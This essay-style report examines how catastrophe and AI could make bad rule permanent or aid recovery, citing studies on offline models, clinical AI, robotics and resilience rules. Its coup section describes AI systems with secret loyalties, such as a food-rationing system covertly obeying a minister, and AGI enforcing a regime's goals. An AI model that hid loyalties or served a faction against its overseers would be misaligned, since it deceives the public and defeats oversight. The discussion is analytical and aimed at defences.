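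But a stored copy preserves only the regime's goals. To rule, the AGI would also need electricity, working chips, and robots or loyal followers. A disaster that destroyed these would end its rule unless someone later reloaded a copy and restored it to power. Once AI was self-sufficient, machines could do this without human help, and the regime could outlast even a disaster that killed most of its subjects.

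#### From ten years to ten thousand

Rulers wouldn't need to make their power permanent all at once. MacAskill imagines leaders who can be fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years, and who use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If they had a 90% chance of getting through each period, the chance that they would get through ten periods, or 10,230 years, is:

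*0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%*

A regime whose yearly chance of falling stayed at 1%, like the one in the previous section, would almost certainly fall long before then. The difference comes entirely from assuming that the rulers become steadily more secure. MacAskill gives several reasons why they might. A world government has no foreign rivals. Inventions would upset the political order less often once people had discovered nearly everything. Rulers might live indefinitely, or leave power to AI copies of themselves. They might also be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems that would eventually make up most of the population, and perhaps those of children. If they used this power to make their subjects support the regime, they would have little need to spy on them.

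The argument depends on technologies that don't exist yet, and it has other weaknesses. A regime would have to give an AGI the right goals without serious mistakes, and nobody can yet reliably check a model's goals. An AGI that kept learning might also come to interpret its constitution differently. For example, a constitution that protects citizens may not make clear whether it protects a digital copy of a citizen's mind. The rulers could ask the original AGI, but if it had never encountered such a case, its answer might be little better than a guess. These problems make it harder to be confident that the regime would last forever rather than for a few centuries, though they don't show that it would fall.

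#### Protecting a good government

The same four steps could protect a constitution that guaranteed elections and free speech. Countries could also sign a treaty and have AI enforce it in each country, provided each could verify what the others' systems were designed to do. Survivors might want such protection, for example to make it much harder for another warlord to seize power after they had just overthrown one.

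An AGI that preserved a good society's institutions would also preserve its mistakes. One that had enforced the US Constitution as it stood in 1850 would have protected slavery. MacAskill therefore suggests in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. Thomas Jefferson proposed a 19-year limit. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, similarly started with interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and those came into force four years later.

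### Emergency powers and coups

People would have good reasons to accept a very powerful government after a catastrophe, because someone would have to ration food, enforce quarantines, commandeer fuel and perhaps postpone elections. Emergency rule sometimes ends on time. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945, but voters removed Winston Churchill less than three months after victory in Europe. In Germany, however, Hitler's government suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire of 1933, and they stayed suspended until the regime's defeat 12 years later.

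Rulers who want to keep emergency powers have always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, clerks can lose paperwork and engineers can go on strike. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. If AI did these people's jobs, a ruler would no longer need their cooperation.

In a simple example, a coup succeeds only if 20 army units all obey, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that none refuses is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If a single AI system controls all 20 units and also has a 10% chance of refusing, the coup has a 90% chance of succeeding. The AI is no more obedient than a human commander, but the coup now depends on one decision instead of 20. In reality, human refusals aren't fully independent because soldiers watch what others do, but their decisions vary more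 than those of copies of the same model would.

A catastrophe could speed up this replacement, because a government that had lost half its police and officials would have an obvious reason to use AI instead. People could also lose their economic influence. MacAskill warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic once neither their economies nor their armies need human labour.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). According to Forethought, they identify three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group take over:

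- AI systems could be openly loyal to a leader instead of to the institutions they serve.
- They could have secret loyalties that nobody can detect. For example, a system that seemed to ration food fairly might secretly obey the minister who had commissioned it.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that was exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

MacAskill's suggested defences include requiring AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and having more than one branch of government oversee it. Some of these would be hard to maintain after a catastrophe. Only one supplier might still be operating, and a parliament couldn't oversee military AI if its members were dead or scattered.

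A refusal trained into the AI might hold up better, especially if nobody left alive could retrain the model. Hungry and frightened soldiers may obey orders they would normally refuse, but hunger wouldn't affect an AI. If the AI in the example had a 99% chance of refusing, the coup would have a 1% chance of succeeding, compared with 12% when it depended on human units. So using AI in the army could make a coup much easier or much harder, depending on how developers had designed the AI and who could change it afterwards.

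### Would delay or a warning help?

A catastrophe severe enough to destroy democracy might also destroy the chip factories and data centres needed to build AGI. In that case, a local warlord could easily seize power, but he would have no AGI to make his rule permanent. His regime might end long before survivors rebuilt the necessary industry.

How much this delay helps depends on its length. In an invented example, a catastrophe leaves a country under a dictatorship. Each year a dictatorship has a 2% chance of becoming a democracy, and a democracy has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship. The chance that the country is a dictatorship after *n* years is then:

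*1/3 + 2/3 × 0.97ⁿ*

| AGI arrives after | Chance that the country is a dictatorship |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 82% |
| 50 years | 48% |
| 200 years | 33% |

After 200 years the chance is almost the same as if the country had started as a democracy, so the catastrophe no longer has much influence on the values of whoever builds AGI. A moderate catastrophe, which ruins political institutions but spares computers and engineers, may therefore pose the greatest risk of permanent bad rule. A severe pandemic could do this, and so could a war that didn't reach the main chipmaking countries. A full collapse would do more damage in almost every other way, but it would leave much more time for bad regimes to fall before anyone built AGI.

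The example assumes that a dictatorship doesn't become more secure with age. MacAskill and Guive Assadi, writing for Forethought, describe a dictator who first secures power for only 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and reaches AGI before those run out. Until then, weaker AI might keep him in power by reading people's messages and identifying possible rebels.

Delaying advanced AI might even be good for humanity. Beckstead considers the argument that a catastrophe could set industry back further than science and moral progress, so that society would be more mature by the time it built the technology. He isn't persuaded, because it's hard to prepare for a technology decades before it arrives. He thinks the quality of the people and institutions in charge matters more, and he would rather have capable scientists in open societies develop AI than less careful ones working for an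 authoritarian government in a violent world. This is a strong reply if the catastrophe would make institutions worse, but that is the point in dispute.

Survivors might also treat the catastrophe as a warning and prepare better for the next one, but Beckstead replies that people learn fairly narrow lessons. People often cite the 1918 flu to argue for better protection against pandemics, but it seems to have done much less to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. Any lesson would also come only after hundreds of millions of deaths.

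MacAskill agrees that warnings have some effect but thinks COVID-19 shows that the effect is limited. In his view, the world is not much better prepared for another pandemic than it was before. In some ways it's worse off, because pandemics have become more politicised and confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen.

COVID is an imperfect test, since a far deadlier disaster might change people's behaviour more. But people would still have to agree on what had caused the disaster and what would prevent another. They could also learn a lesson that made lock-in more likely. After a terrible engineered pandemic, for example, many might conclude that only a world government with permanent emergency powers could keep them safe.

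### When does a worse future count as existential?

A global totalitarian regime that nobody ever escapes would be an existential catastrophe, according to MacAskill and Assadi, but a permanent and somewhat authoritarian world government might not be, because the loss might not be drastic enough.

They illustrate the difference with an invented choice. Advanced biological weapons have created a 1% chance that terrorists will cause human extinction this century. A strong world government would reduce this to zero, but it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase control over citizens, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if humanity avoids one. The effect of forming the government is:

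*(P_new − P_old) × K_old + P_new × (K_new − K_old)*

*= (1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04*

The first term is the gain from lower existential risk and the second is the loss from a worse future. On balance, forming the government reduces the expected value of the future by 4% of what it would be worth without the government, even though it makes humanity safer. Bostrom has suggested a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and anyone who applied it strictly would form the government. The survivors of a pandemic could face a similar choice, and it would be close if they expected the government to make the future about 1% worse.

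MacAskill and Assadi reject "Dichotomy", the assumption that nearly all possible futures are either excellent or almost worthless. If it were true, reducing existential risk would be almost the only thing that mattered. But a permanent dictator could use humanity's resources well, badly or anywhere in between. Several groups could also divide those resources, and some could use their share far better than others.

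A weaker version of Dichotomy is harder to dismiss. Perhaps most of the flawed arrangements that could become permanent would deprive humanity of more than 90% of the value it could otherwise have achieved. They would then count as existential catastrophes even under the stricter of the two thresholds Greaves suggests, and cases like the world government would be rare exceptions. Whether this is right depends on ethics as well as politics, because it requires judging how much better the best possible future would be than a merely pleasant one.

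It's easier to say whether survivors have recovered, because recovery requires self-government. People who can never remove their rulers haven't recovered, however rich they are, but a free society with a slightly worse permanent constitution has, although it has lost something.

AI could also make bad rule permanent without any catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi think some kind of lock-in, good or bad, is at least as likely this century as human extinction. If the chance of permanent dictatorship were 10% without a catastrophe and 15% after one, the whole 15% would count towards the non-recovery probability, but preventing the catastrophe would lower the chance of permanent dictatorship by only five percentage points.

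## How could AI help survivors recover?

AI could also make recovery easier. Survivors could ask it how to treat an injury or repair a pump when nobody nearby knows, and could use it to learn trades whose practitioners had died. It could speed up the search for vaccines, plan how to allocate scarce food and repair crews, and eventually control machines that do the work of missing people. Rodriguez expects survivors to rebuild in most cases even without AI, using books, salvage and their own memories, so AI's value depends on how much it would add to these.

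Different kinds of help need different AI to be running.

| When AI helps | Examples | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Before the disaster | Designing vaccines, writing manuals | Nothing afterwards, if people have stored the results |
| During it | Advising clinics, planning repairs and rations | Data centres and networks, or local computers with their own power |
| In the years after it | Answering questions, teaching trades | Laptops and phones |
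| During later rebuilding | Running farm and factory machines | Robots, spare parts and a steady power supply |

### Asking a laptop

The programmer Simon Willison keeps a couple of open-weight models on a USB stick in case civilization collapses. Willison (2025) compares this to having "a weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia".

One large advantage of a model over an encyclopedia is that people can describe a problem in their own words. A farmer who finds orange powder on her wheat can't look it up in an index if she doesn't know it's a fungus called rust. A model could suggest the likely disease, ask her about the weather and explain in her own language what to do. Dartnell tells 80,000 Hours that survivors who knew which inventions to try could skip hundreds of years of fumbling.

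In *HandsOnAid*, Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026) trained a small model on 5,550 first-aid questions and answers and tested it on 41 new questions. On a phone with no network connection, the model took about 15 seconds to answer in full. Four much larger AI models marked the answers out of 5, and a medical professional who marked a sample gave similar scores. The best version of the small model averaged only 2.51. None of its answers earned a 5, the mark for an answer that a layperson could follow without other help, and 13% of its marks were 0 or 1, mostly for answers that were wrong or dangerous.

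*Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, John and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with a newer model that answers questions about pregnancy and newborns in Nigeria. Clinicians accepted 147 of its 150 answers, and it ran offline on an ordinary phone about as fast as the first-aid model.

But the two teams graded answers about emergencies differently. Twenty of the Nigerian questions were about emergencies such as severe bleeding, and a good answer had to send the woman for immediate in-person care. Salvi and colleagues gave at most 2 points to an answer that only told people to call emergency services. Salvi's standard fits a collapse better, because there might be no hospital to send anyone to.

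Survivors with a laptop could run larger models than these. Willison (2026) runs one with 27 billion parameters on his laptop, more than ten times as many as the first-aid model has. A model that size would probably make fewer mistakes, but survivors without a doctor would still struggle to spot them.

### A model, an encyclopedia or a manual?

| | Offline language model | Offline encyclopedia | Printed manual |
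|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Often right, but may invent a dose or a step | Readers can see the sources, though errors remain | Experts have usually checked it, but it may be out of date |
| Usability | Responds to the reader's own description | Readers must find the right article, which may explain a pump without saying how to fix one | Clear steps, but only for problems the writer foresaw |
| Power | Around 60 watts on a laptop | A few watts on a phone | None |
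| Durability | Lasts as long as people have devices that can run it | Lasts as long as people have devices that can display it | Years in a damp place, centuries in a dry one |

The solar panel in the earlier example, which supplied about 300 usable watt-hours a day, could run a model on the laptop for five hours. The same energy could power a phone showing an encyclopedia at 3 watts for 100 hours, enough for dozens of people to read on their own phones each day. English Wikipedia with pictures takes up roughly 100 gigabytes and fits on a memory card, so survivors who had planned ahead could easily have both the encyclopedia and the model. They could keep the laptop for questions that nobody could answer by reading.

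Software can also combine a model with a stored text, by searching the text for relevant passages and giving these to the model along with the question. *Pocket RAG* (2026) found that this consistently made an offline first-aid model more accurate, though the test used multiple-choice questions, which are much simpler than a real emergency. Salvi and colleagues found a gain of only 0.17 points, which could be chance. Their software searched only the examples on which they had already trained the model, so it supplied no new information.

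The wrong passage can make an answer worse. Okenla and colleagues compared 74 answers with and without retrieved passages. With the passages, 11 were better, 52 were about the same and 11 were worse. The passages caused the problem in four of the worse cases. Survivors could avoid some of these mistakes by using the model to find the right page and then reading it themselves, which would be especially sensible for drug doses.

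### Advice where the experts have died

The company Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. If a catastrophe killed more than nine-tenths of the doctors in an average OECD country but no one else, the country would have about as few doctors per person as sub-Saharan Africa does now.

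Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician has to read a red warning before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

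The clinicians also seemed to learn from the AI. Over the study, the share of their visits that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35%. This is encouraging for recovery, because people could still use what they had learned if the AI stopped working. But patients in the two groups were about equally likely to feel better afterwards, and several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

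*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Penda of whether the tool improved patients' health. The trial followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Clinicians with the tool did write better notes and choose more appropriate treatment plans.

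AI had little room to improve these patients' outcomes, because treatment succeeded for about 98% of them anyway. It might help more after a catastrophe, when patients would be sicker and fewer people would know how to treat them, but it could also help less if the right drugs weren't available.

People may also ignore good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases, and the experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 72%.

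People with no medical training have more trouble using AI for medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Three AI models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using those models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than a control group who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

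One reason was that people left out important information. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message described the problem only partly. The AI also gave different advice to two people who reported very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, telling one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and newer models may ask better questions. Survivors couldn't search the internet, so AI might still be better than their alternatives.

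A trial in Lesotho gives more reason for optimism about helpers with little training. *Lay community health worker-led care with mobile decision support for uncontrolled hypertension* (Gerber, Sanchez-Samaniego and colleagues, 2026) studied 547 adults with high blood pressure in remote villages. Lesotho's lay health workers normally get six weeks of basic training. In some villages, they prescribed pills and adjusted the doses with the help of a phone app. In others, they referred people to a clinic. After a year, 58% of the first group had their blood pressure under control, compared with 48% of the second.

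The app followed fixed rules and didn't use a language model, which suggests survivors wouldn't always need the most advanced AI. But the trial compared two whole services, so much of the benefit may have come from treating people at home. A similar trial, *Community health worker-led versus facility-based type 2 diabetes care in rural Lesotho*, had promising results but was too small to be conclusive.

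There is less evidence about farming. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) reports that 70% of farmers who used the AI adviser FarmerChat said they had applied its advice within 30 days. But Digital Green was reporting on its own product, and applying advice doesn't necessarily produce more food. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* describes a better test, a randomised trial in 600 Kenyan villages that measures harvests and income. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026) describes another, which runs until January 2028.

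| Study | What resembled a disaster | What survivors might lack |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues, Agweyu and colleagues | Few doctors and many patients | Internet access, trained clinicians, tests, drugs |
| Bean and colleagues | No doctor to ask | AI models that run in data centres |
| Gerber and colleagues | Lay workers in remote villages | Factory-made pills, remote supervision |
| Digital Green | Farmers with little access to advisers | A phone network, normal weather, seeds and tools for sale |

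None of these studies took place during a collapse, when people might be hungry, frightened and suspicious. *Information delivery in times of crisis*, a study of text-message advice to maize farmers in Myanmar, points out that people trust outside information less during violent conflict. A model's farming advice could also be wrong after a nuclear war, because its training data would describe a warmer and sunnier climate.

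### Knowing a fact and having a skill

Severe diarrhoea kills mainly through dehydration, and a drink made from six level teaspoons of sugar and half a teaspoon of salt in a litre of clean water can prevent many of these deaths. Someone who has never heard of it can make it correctly on the first attempt. Survivors could get the recipe from an AI model, an encyclopedia or a manual.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, noticed a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She credits the AI Consult software with helping her catch a heart defect she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the defect. The software couldn't listen to the child, so its usefulness depended on Njeri having a stethoscope and knowing how to use it. The child still needed medicines and perhaps surgery.

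Much of what survivors would have to relearn depends on tacit knowledge like hers, which limits all three sources of information. A manual can explain in three lines how to tighten a tourniquet, but the reader still has to do it quickly on someone who is screaming. People forget even what they were taught hands-on. *The effect of external bleeding control training courses* reviews courses for laypeople in poorer countries and reports that participants' knowledge and skills had declined substantially after a few months.

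Two experiments with novices show that practical work can be much harder than answering questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 153 novices over eight weeks in a real laboratory. AI didn't significantly increase the share who completed the main tasks, though people who had it tended to get further. Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how someone's hands move. Survivors could store videos too, but these take up much more space than text.

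Matching written instructions to physical parts is also hard. *Lost in Instructions* (2026) describes a small study in which blind people assembled and repaired products with AI-written instructions, and their accuracy stayed below 50%. One product had 15 kinds of parts, some of which felt the same. Sighted survivors would do better, particularly if they could photograph the parts for the model, but someone who had never opened a pump might have similar trouble telling one seal from another.

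AI can sometimes guide people through manual tasks as they do them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a trial in which eight nurses with no ultrasound experience took a short course, then scanned the hearts of 240 patients using software that told them how to move the probe. Experts judged 98.8% of the scans good enough to answer several basic questions about the heart. In *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality*, however, similar software helped experienced users but not novices. The researchers suspect that the novices couldn't yet control the probe well enough to benefit, though their study was small and gave people little training.

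*Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of such software, finds that several randomised trials support the more hopeful result. Most of these trials measured whether experts liked the images, not whether patients got better. A survivor would also need a working ultrasound machine and someone who could treat whatever it revealed.

Technology may be better at teaching skills when it can measure what the learner does. *Development of an AI-powered AR glasses system for real-time first aid guidance* (Abo-Zahhad, Zakaria and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of an app that corrects people as they practise CPR. The share of its users' CPR that was effective rose from 23% to 61%, while people in an ordinary class finished at 40%. But the paper also cites an analysis of nine trials with 855 people that found no clear difference between learning CPR with a headset and learning from a teacher.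 Even matching a teacher would help survivors who had headsets but no teacher.

AI might be most useful for helping the remaining experts teach. Suppose ten nurses survive and each can train two new nurses a year, who then start teaching too. After three years there would be 10 × 3³ = 270 nurses. If AI taught the facts and left the nurses more time for practical lessons, each might train four people a year, and there would be 10 × 5³ = 1,250. These numbers are invented, and real training takes longer, but a modest improvement in teaching could make a large difference after several rounds. If no nurses survived, AI would have to teach the practical skills as well.

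### A town without water engineers

Imagine a town of 2,000 people whose water engineers have all died. It has a river, a damaged treatment plant and a 45-kilogram drum of chlorine powder. Someone has a 100-watt solar panel and a laptop with an AI model that runs offline.

The model could quickly supply the basic facts. The townspeople should let cloudy water settle and pass it through sand, because dirt uses up chlorine and protects germs. Then they should add chlorine and wait at least half an hour. If each person gets 15 litres a day, a common minimum in humanitarian emergencies, and each litre needs 2 milligrams of chlorine, the town needs:

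*2,000 × 15 × 2 = 60,000 milligrams, or 60 grams of chlorine a day*

If the powder is 65% chlorine, this takes about 92 grams. The drum would last around 16 months, or somewhat less because the powder weakens with age. Boiling even 2 litres per person instead would burn roughly 4 tonnes of wood a day.

But the correct dose depends on the river water, which the model can't test. It could give instructions for adding different amounts of chlorine to several buckets and checking how much remains after half an hour. People would need test strips for this, perhaps from a swimming pool, or would have to rely on a faint smell of chlorine. They should also check the arithmetic by hand and compare the result with the label on the drum, because a misplaced decimal point would make the dose ten times too weak or too strong.

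The laptop can't move the water either. Raising 30,000 litres by 30 metres with a pump that is 50% efficient takes about 5 kilowatt-hours, more than ten times what the panel produces in a day. The town could carry water by hand, or ask the model how to salvage more panels and connect them to a pump. If the pump's bearings had seized, someone would have to take it apart. The model might recognise the parts in a photograph, but a person would have to check by hand whether the shaft turned freely.

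Once the powder ran out, the town could make chlorine by passing electricity through salt water. Commercial devices use around 5 kilowatt-hours and 3 kilograms of salt for each kilogram of chlorine, so a day's supply would take 300 watt-hours. This is all the usable energy the panel provides each day, so the town would have to choose between running the laptop and disinfecting its water until it found a second panel. It would also need electrodes that don't corrode quickly, and people who knew to keep the equipment well ventilated.

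Who uses the laptop could matter as much as which model is on it. A plumber who had never treated water would probably get more from it than an accountant would. Some evidence for this comes from a very different job, grocery delivery. INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026) reports on an experiment with nearly 6,000 Instacart shoppers, in which experience strongly affected who gained most from AI guidance.

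With the laptop, the town would probably have safer water within days. Without it, people might get the same instructions from a library book or an old chlorine label, if they could find one. The laptop would help most when something unexpected happened, such as the water turning brown after a storm, and no book explained what to do.

### Faster vaccines and drugs

AI can greatly shorten drug design, but design is only one stage. Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, entered Phase 3, the last main stage of testing, in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

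Vaccine development can be much faster in an emergency. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and US regulators authorised Moderna's vaccine 342 days later.

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 2 |
| Making and checking doses for the first volunteer | 63 |
| Trials and authorisation | 277 |

If AI had designed this vaccine instantly, it would have arrived two days sooner. But the design was quick because scientists had spent years studying related viruses. AI could save far more time against an unfamiliar germ, where it could replace some of that research, or against a disease like HIV, for which scientists searched for a vaccine for decades without success.

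Other vaccines have taken anywhere from months to years to be approved. In 2009, regulators approved the first vaccines against a new pandemic flu about five months after scientists identified the virus, because manufacturers could adapt the flu vaccine they already made every year. When Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, scientists already had a promising vaccine. A trial in Guinea showed in 2015 that it worked, but no regulator approved it until late 2019.

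Trials take time partly because researchers have to wait for people to fall ill. The number of weeks they need is roughly:

*cases needed / (unvaccinated participants × share who fall ill each week)*

A vaccine trial that needs 150 cases among 15,000 unvaccinated participants takes ten weeks if one in 1,000 falls ill each week, but only one week in a pandemic where one in 100 does. AI could help researchers choose trial sites where the disease was spreading fastest, but it couldn't make side effects appear sooner. Survivors might reasonably accept a less thoroughly tested vaccine if the disease killed a third of the people it infected.

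Manufacturing would then become the main obstacle. By the end of 2021, a year after the first COVID vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, even though the world's factories were intact. AI might improve a factory's output or suggest a substitute for a missing ingredient, but it couldn't replace the factory, its sterile equipment or the cold storage that many vaccines need.

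Designing new medicines faster helps most before a collapse, or during a pandemic that leaves industry working. It might even prevent a collapse. After a collapse, AI would probably do more good by helping people use existing medicines, for example by identifying which antibiotics in an abandoned pharmacy could treat pneumonia.

### Sharing out food and repairs

Good planning can save lives without producing anything new. Suppose a city has one repair crew and three broken water pipes.

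| Pipe | People without water | Days to repair | People helped per day of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 6 | 1,000 |
| B | 4,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| C | 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 |

If the crew starts with the pipe that helps the most people per day of work, it repairs B, then C, then A, and people spend a total of 66,500 person-days without water (the number of people multiplied by the days each waits). That is almost a fifth less than the 81,500 person-days that result from repairing A first, the obvious choice because it serves the most people, followed by B and C.

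Anyone could solve this example with a pencil, but software becomes useful when a city has 40 crews, hundreds of repairs and many complications, such as a pump that can't run until someone fixes a power line. Ordinary optimisation programs have solved problems like this for decades. Language models could help by turning handwritten damage reports into data for these programs and explaining the resulting plan to each crew. Planners could use the same methods for food supplies, as in the study described earlier of New Zealand's crops after a nuclear war.

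A plan can fail if the information behind it is wrong. If a town of 2,000 believes it has 120 tonnes of grain, it can give everyone 400 grams a day for the 150 days until harvest. If it has only 96 tonnes, because rats have eaten some and families have hidden some, the grain runs out 30 days early. AI might notice that the stock was shrinking too fast, but only if someone kept weighing it.

People also have to accept the plan. Families in pipe A's district would wait nine days for water instead of six, and they might reject it even though the average wait had fallen. An AI could set out the calculation for everyone to check, but the town would still have to decide whether hospitals or children should come first. Britain rationed food throughout the Second World War with paper coupons and clerks, so AI is not essential, but it would help most where too few clerks had survived.

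### Machines that replace lost workers

In a society that farms by hand, perhaps 80% of workers grow food. Out of 1,000 workers, that leaves only 200 to make tools, teach or repair power stations. If machines halved the labour needed for farming, 600 would be free for such work. Automating farm work could therefore help industry a great deal, even without robots in factories.

Ordinary tractors can do much of this without AI, as long as survivors have fuel and spare parts. AI would add more where skilled drivers were scarce, or for work too dangerous for people, such as clearing radioactive rubble. It could also help people adapt machines to new jobs. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, worked in two teams to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with Claude completed tasks in about half the time, and only that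 team came close to making the robot fetch a ball by itself.

In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the experiment with a newer model working alone. According to Anthropic's announcement, reposted in Backlist's *Anthropic’s Project Fetch* (2026), the model wrote the programs about 20 times faster than the best human team had the year before, but the robot still failed to fetch the ball. AI's ability to program robots may be improving much faster than the robots' ability to do useful physical work. The experiment also tested only a single task, with an undamaged robot in a warehouse, and repairing a flooded substation would be much harder.

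Much better robots could reduce the number of people needed to restart industry. Estimates of how many people an independent Mars settlement would need offer a rough parallel. Zach Weinersmith, who co-wrote a book on settling space, told 80,000 Hours that it would probably take around a million, and possibly far more. The lowest estimate he found was 100,000, from an analysis that assumed major advances in AI and robotics. Survivors on Earth would have air, soil and abundant scrap metal, so they might need fewer people than a Mars settlement would.

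The robots would also have to last long enough for the population to grow. A population growing by 2% a year would take about 35 years to double. Robots that broke down after ten years could help survivors through the hardest period and give them time to train more workers, but the survivors would then be short of labour again unless they could build replacements.

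## What preparations would keep recovery possible?

The right preparation depends on what fails. If AI stops while everything else works, organisations mainly need people who can do essential work without it. Survivors of a wider collapse would also need food, power and seeds. Stored AI models might help too, but only if survivors had the hardware and electricity to run them.

### Working without AI

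The most direct protection against AI dependence is to keep manual controls and practise using them. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. A utility without hand-operated switches, or without crews who knew the substations, would have taken much longer.

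An organisation can also bring back a skill it has dropped, as long as somebody can still teach it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 2006 and resumed about ten years later, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation.

A hospital could keep its doctors in practice by turning AI off on one working day in 20. It would lose only about a twentieth of AI's benefit, but nobody knows whether this would be enough practice. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study still worked without AI on some days, so if they did lose skill, occasional practice didn't prevent it. Simulators would let staff practise more without putting patients at risk.

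Someone also has to train new people. Price (2026) warns in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a RAND commentary, that training and careers in vital jobs could collapse if employers assume permanent automation is close. A reserve of trained workers might be fairly cheap. If 2,000 people each spent ten days a year practising how to run water plants by hand, this would take 20,000 working days, about what 90 full-time employees work in a year. But a catastrophe that killed 99% of people would leave only about 20 of them, so the reserve should be spread across the country and its members should know how to teach.

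Written procedures help only if a newcomer can follow them. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) recommends testing survival instructions on untrained people and rewriting whatever confuses them. A factory could do the same by asking an accountant to start a pump from the manual while an engineer watches.

Using several AI suppliers protects against a fault at one of them. It protects much less against failures they share, such as the Cloudflare outage that cut off both ChatGPT and Claude, and hardly at all against a long blackout.

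### What current rules require

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025), a set of guidelines that began in Australia, is the closest thing to a rule that critical services must be able to run alone. It asks operators of services such as power and water to prepare to keep running for three months with their vital control systems cut off from the internet, suppliers and their own office networks. Staff would probably have to do by hand any automated task that normally uses those connections. Under the guidelines, operators should also be able to rebuild the systems completely, using tested offline backups and spare equipment stored close to where they would need it.

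One of the guidance's examples is the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. After criminals broke into its office computers, the company shut down all 8,850 kilometres of pipeline as a precaution, and the US East Coast had fuel shortages for a week.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched its own version in May 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA tells operators to assume that internet connections and suppliers will be unreliable in a conflict, and to plan to work in isolation "for weeks to months". TechInformed reports that operators should also practise replacing systems or switching to manual processes in case isolation fails. The American Hospital Association (2026) has passed the advice on to hospitals. In July, CISA (2026) and partners including Australia and the FBI published more detailed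 guidance on isolation.

None of this is compulsory in the United States, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) points out, though it may influence future inspections, insurance disputes and lawsuits. The guidance tests dependence on AI only indirectly. An operator that relied on cloud-based AI would fail the standard because it couldn't run in isolation, but one whose AI ran on a computer inside the isolated network could meet the standard and still be unable to work without that AI.

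Binding rules in other sectors have similar gaps. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025, requires them to have tested plans for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function. A bank can satisfy this with a plan to move to another cloud provider. North American grid operators have to test black-start power stations at least every three years, but they don't have to restore the grid without software in these tests. No rule or regular exercise in finance, energy, health or defence seems to require a critical service to prove it can run for months without AI.

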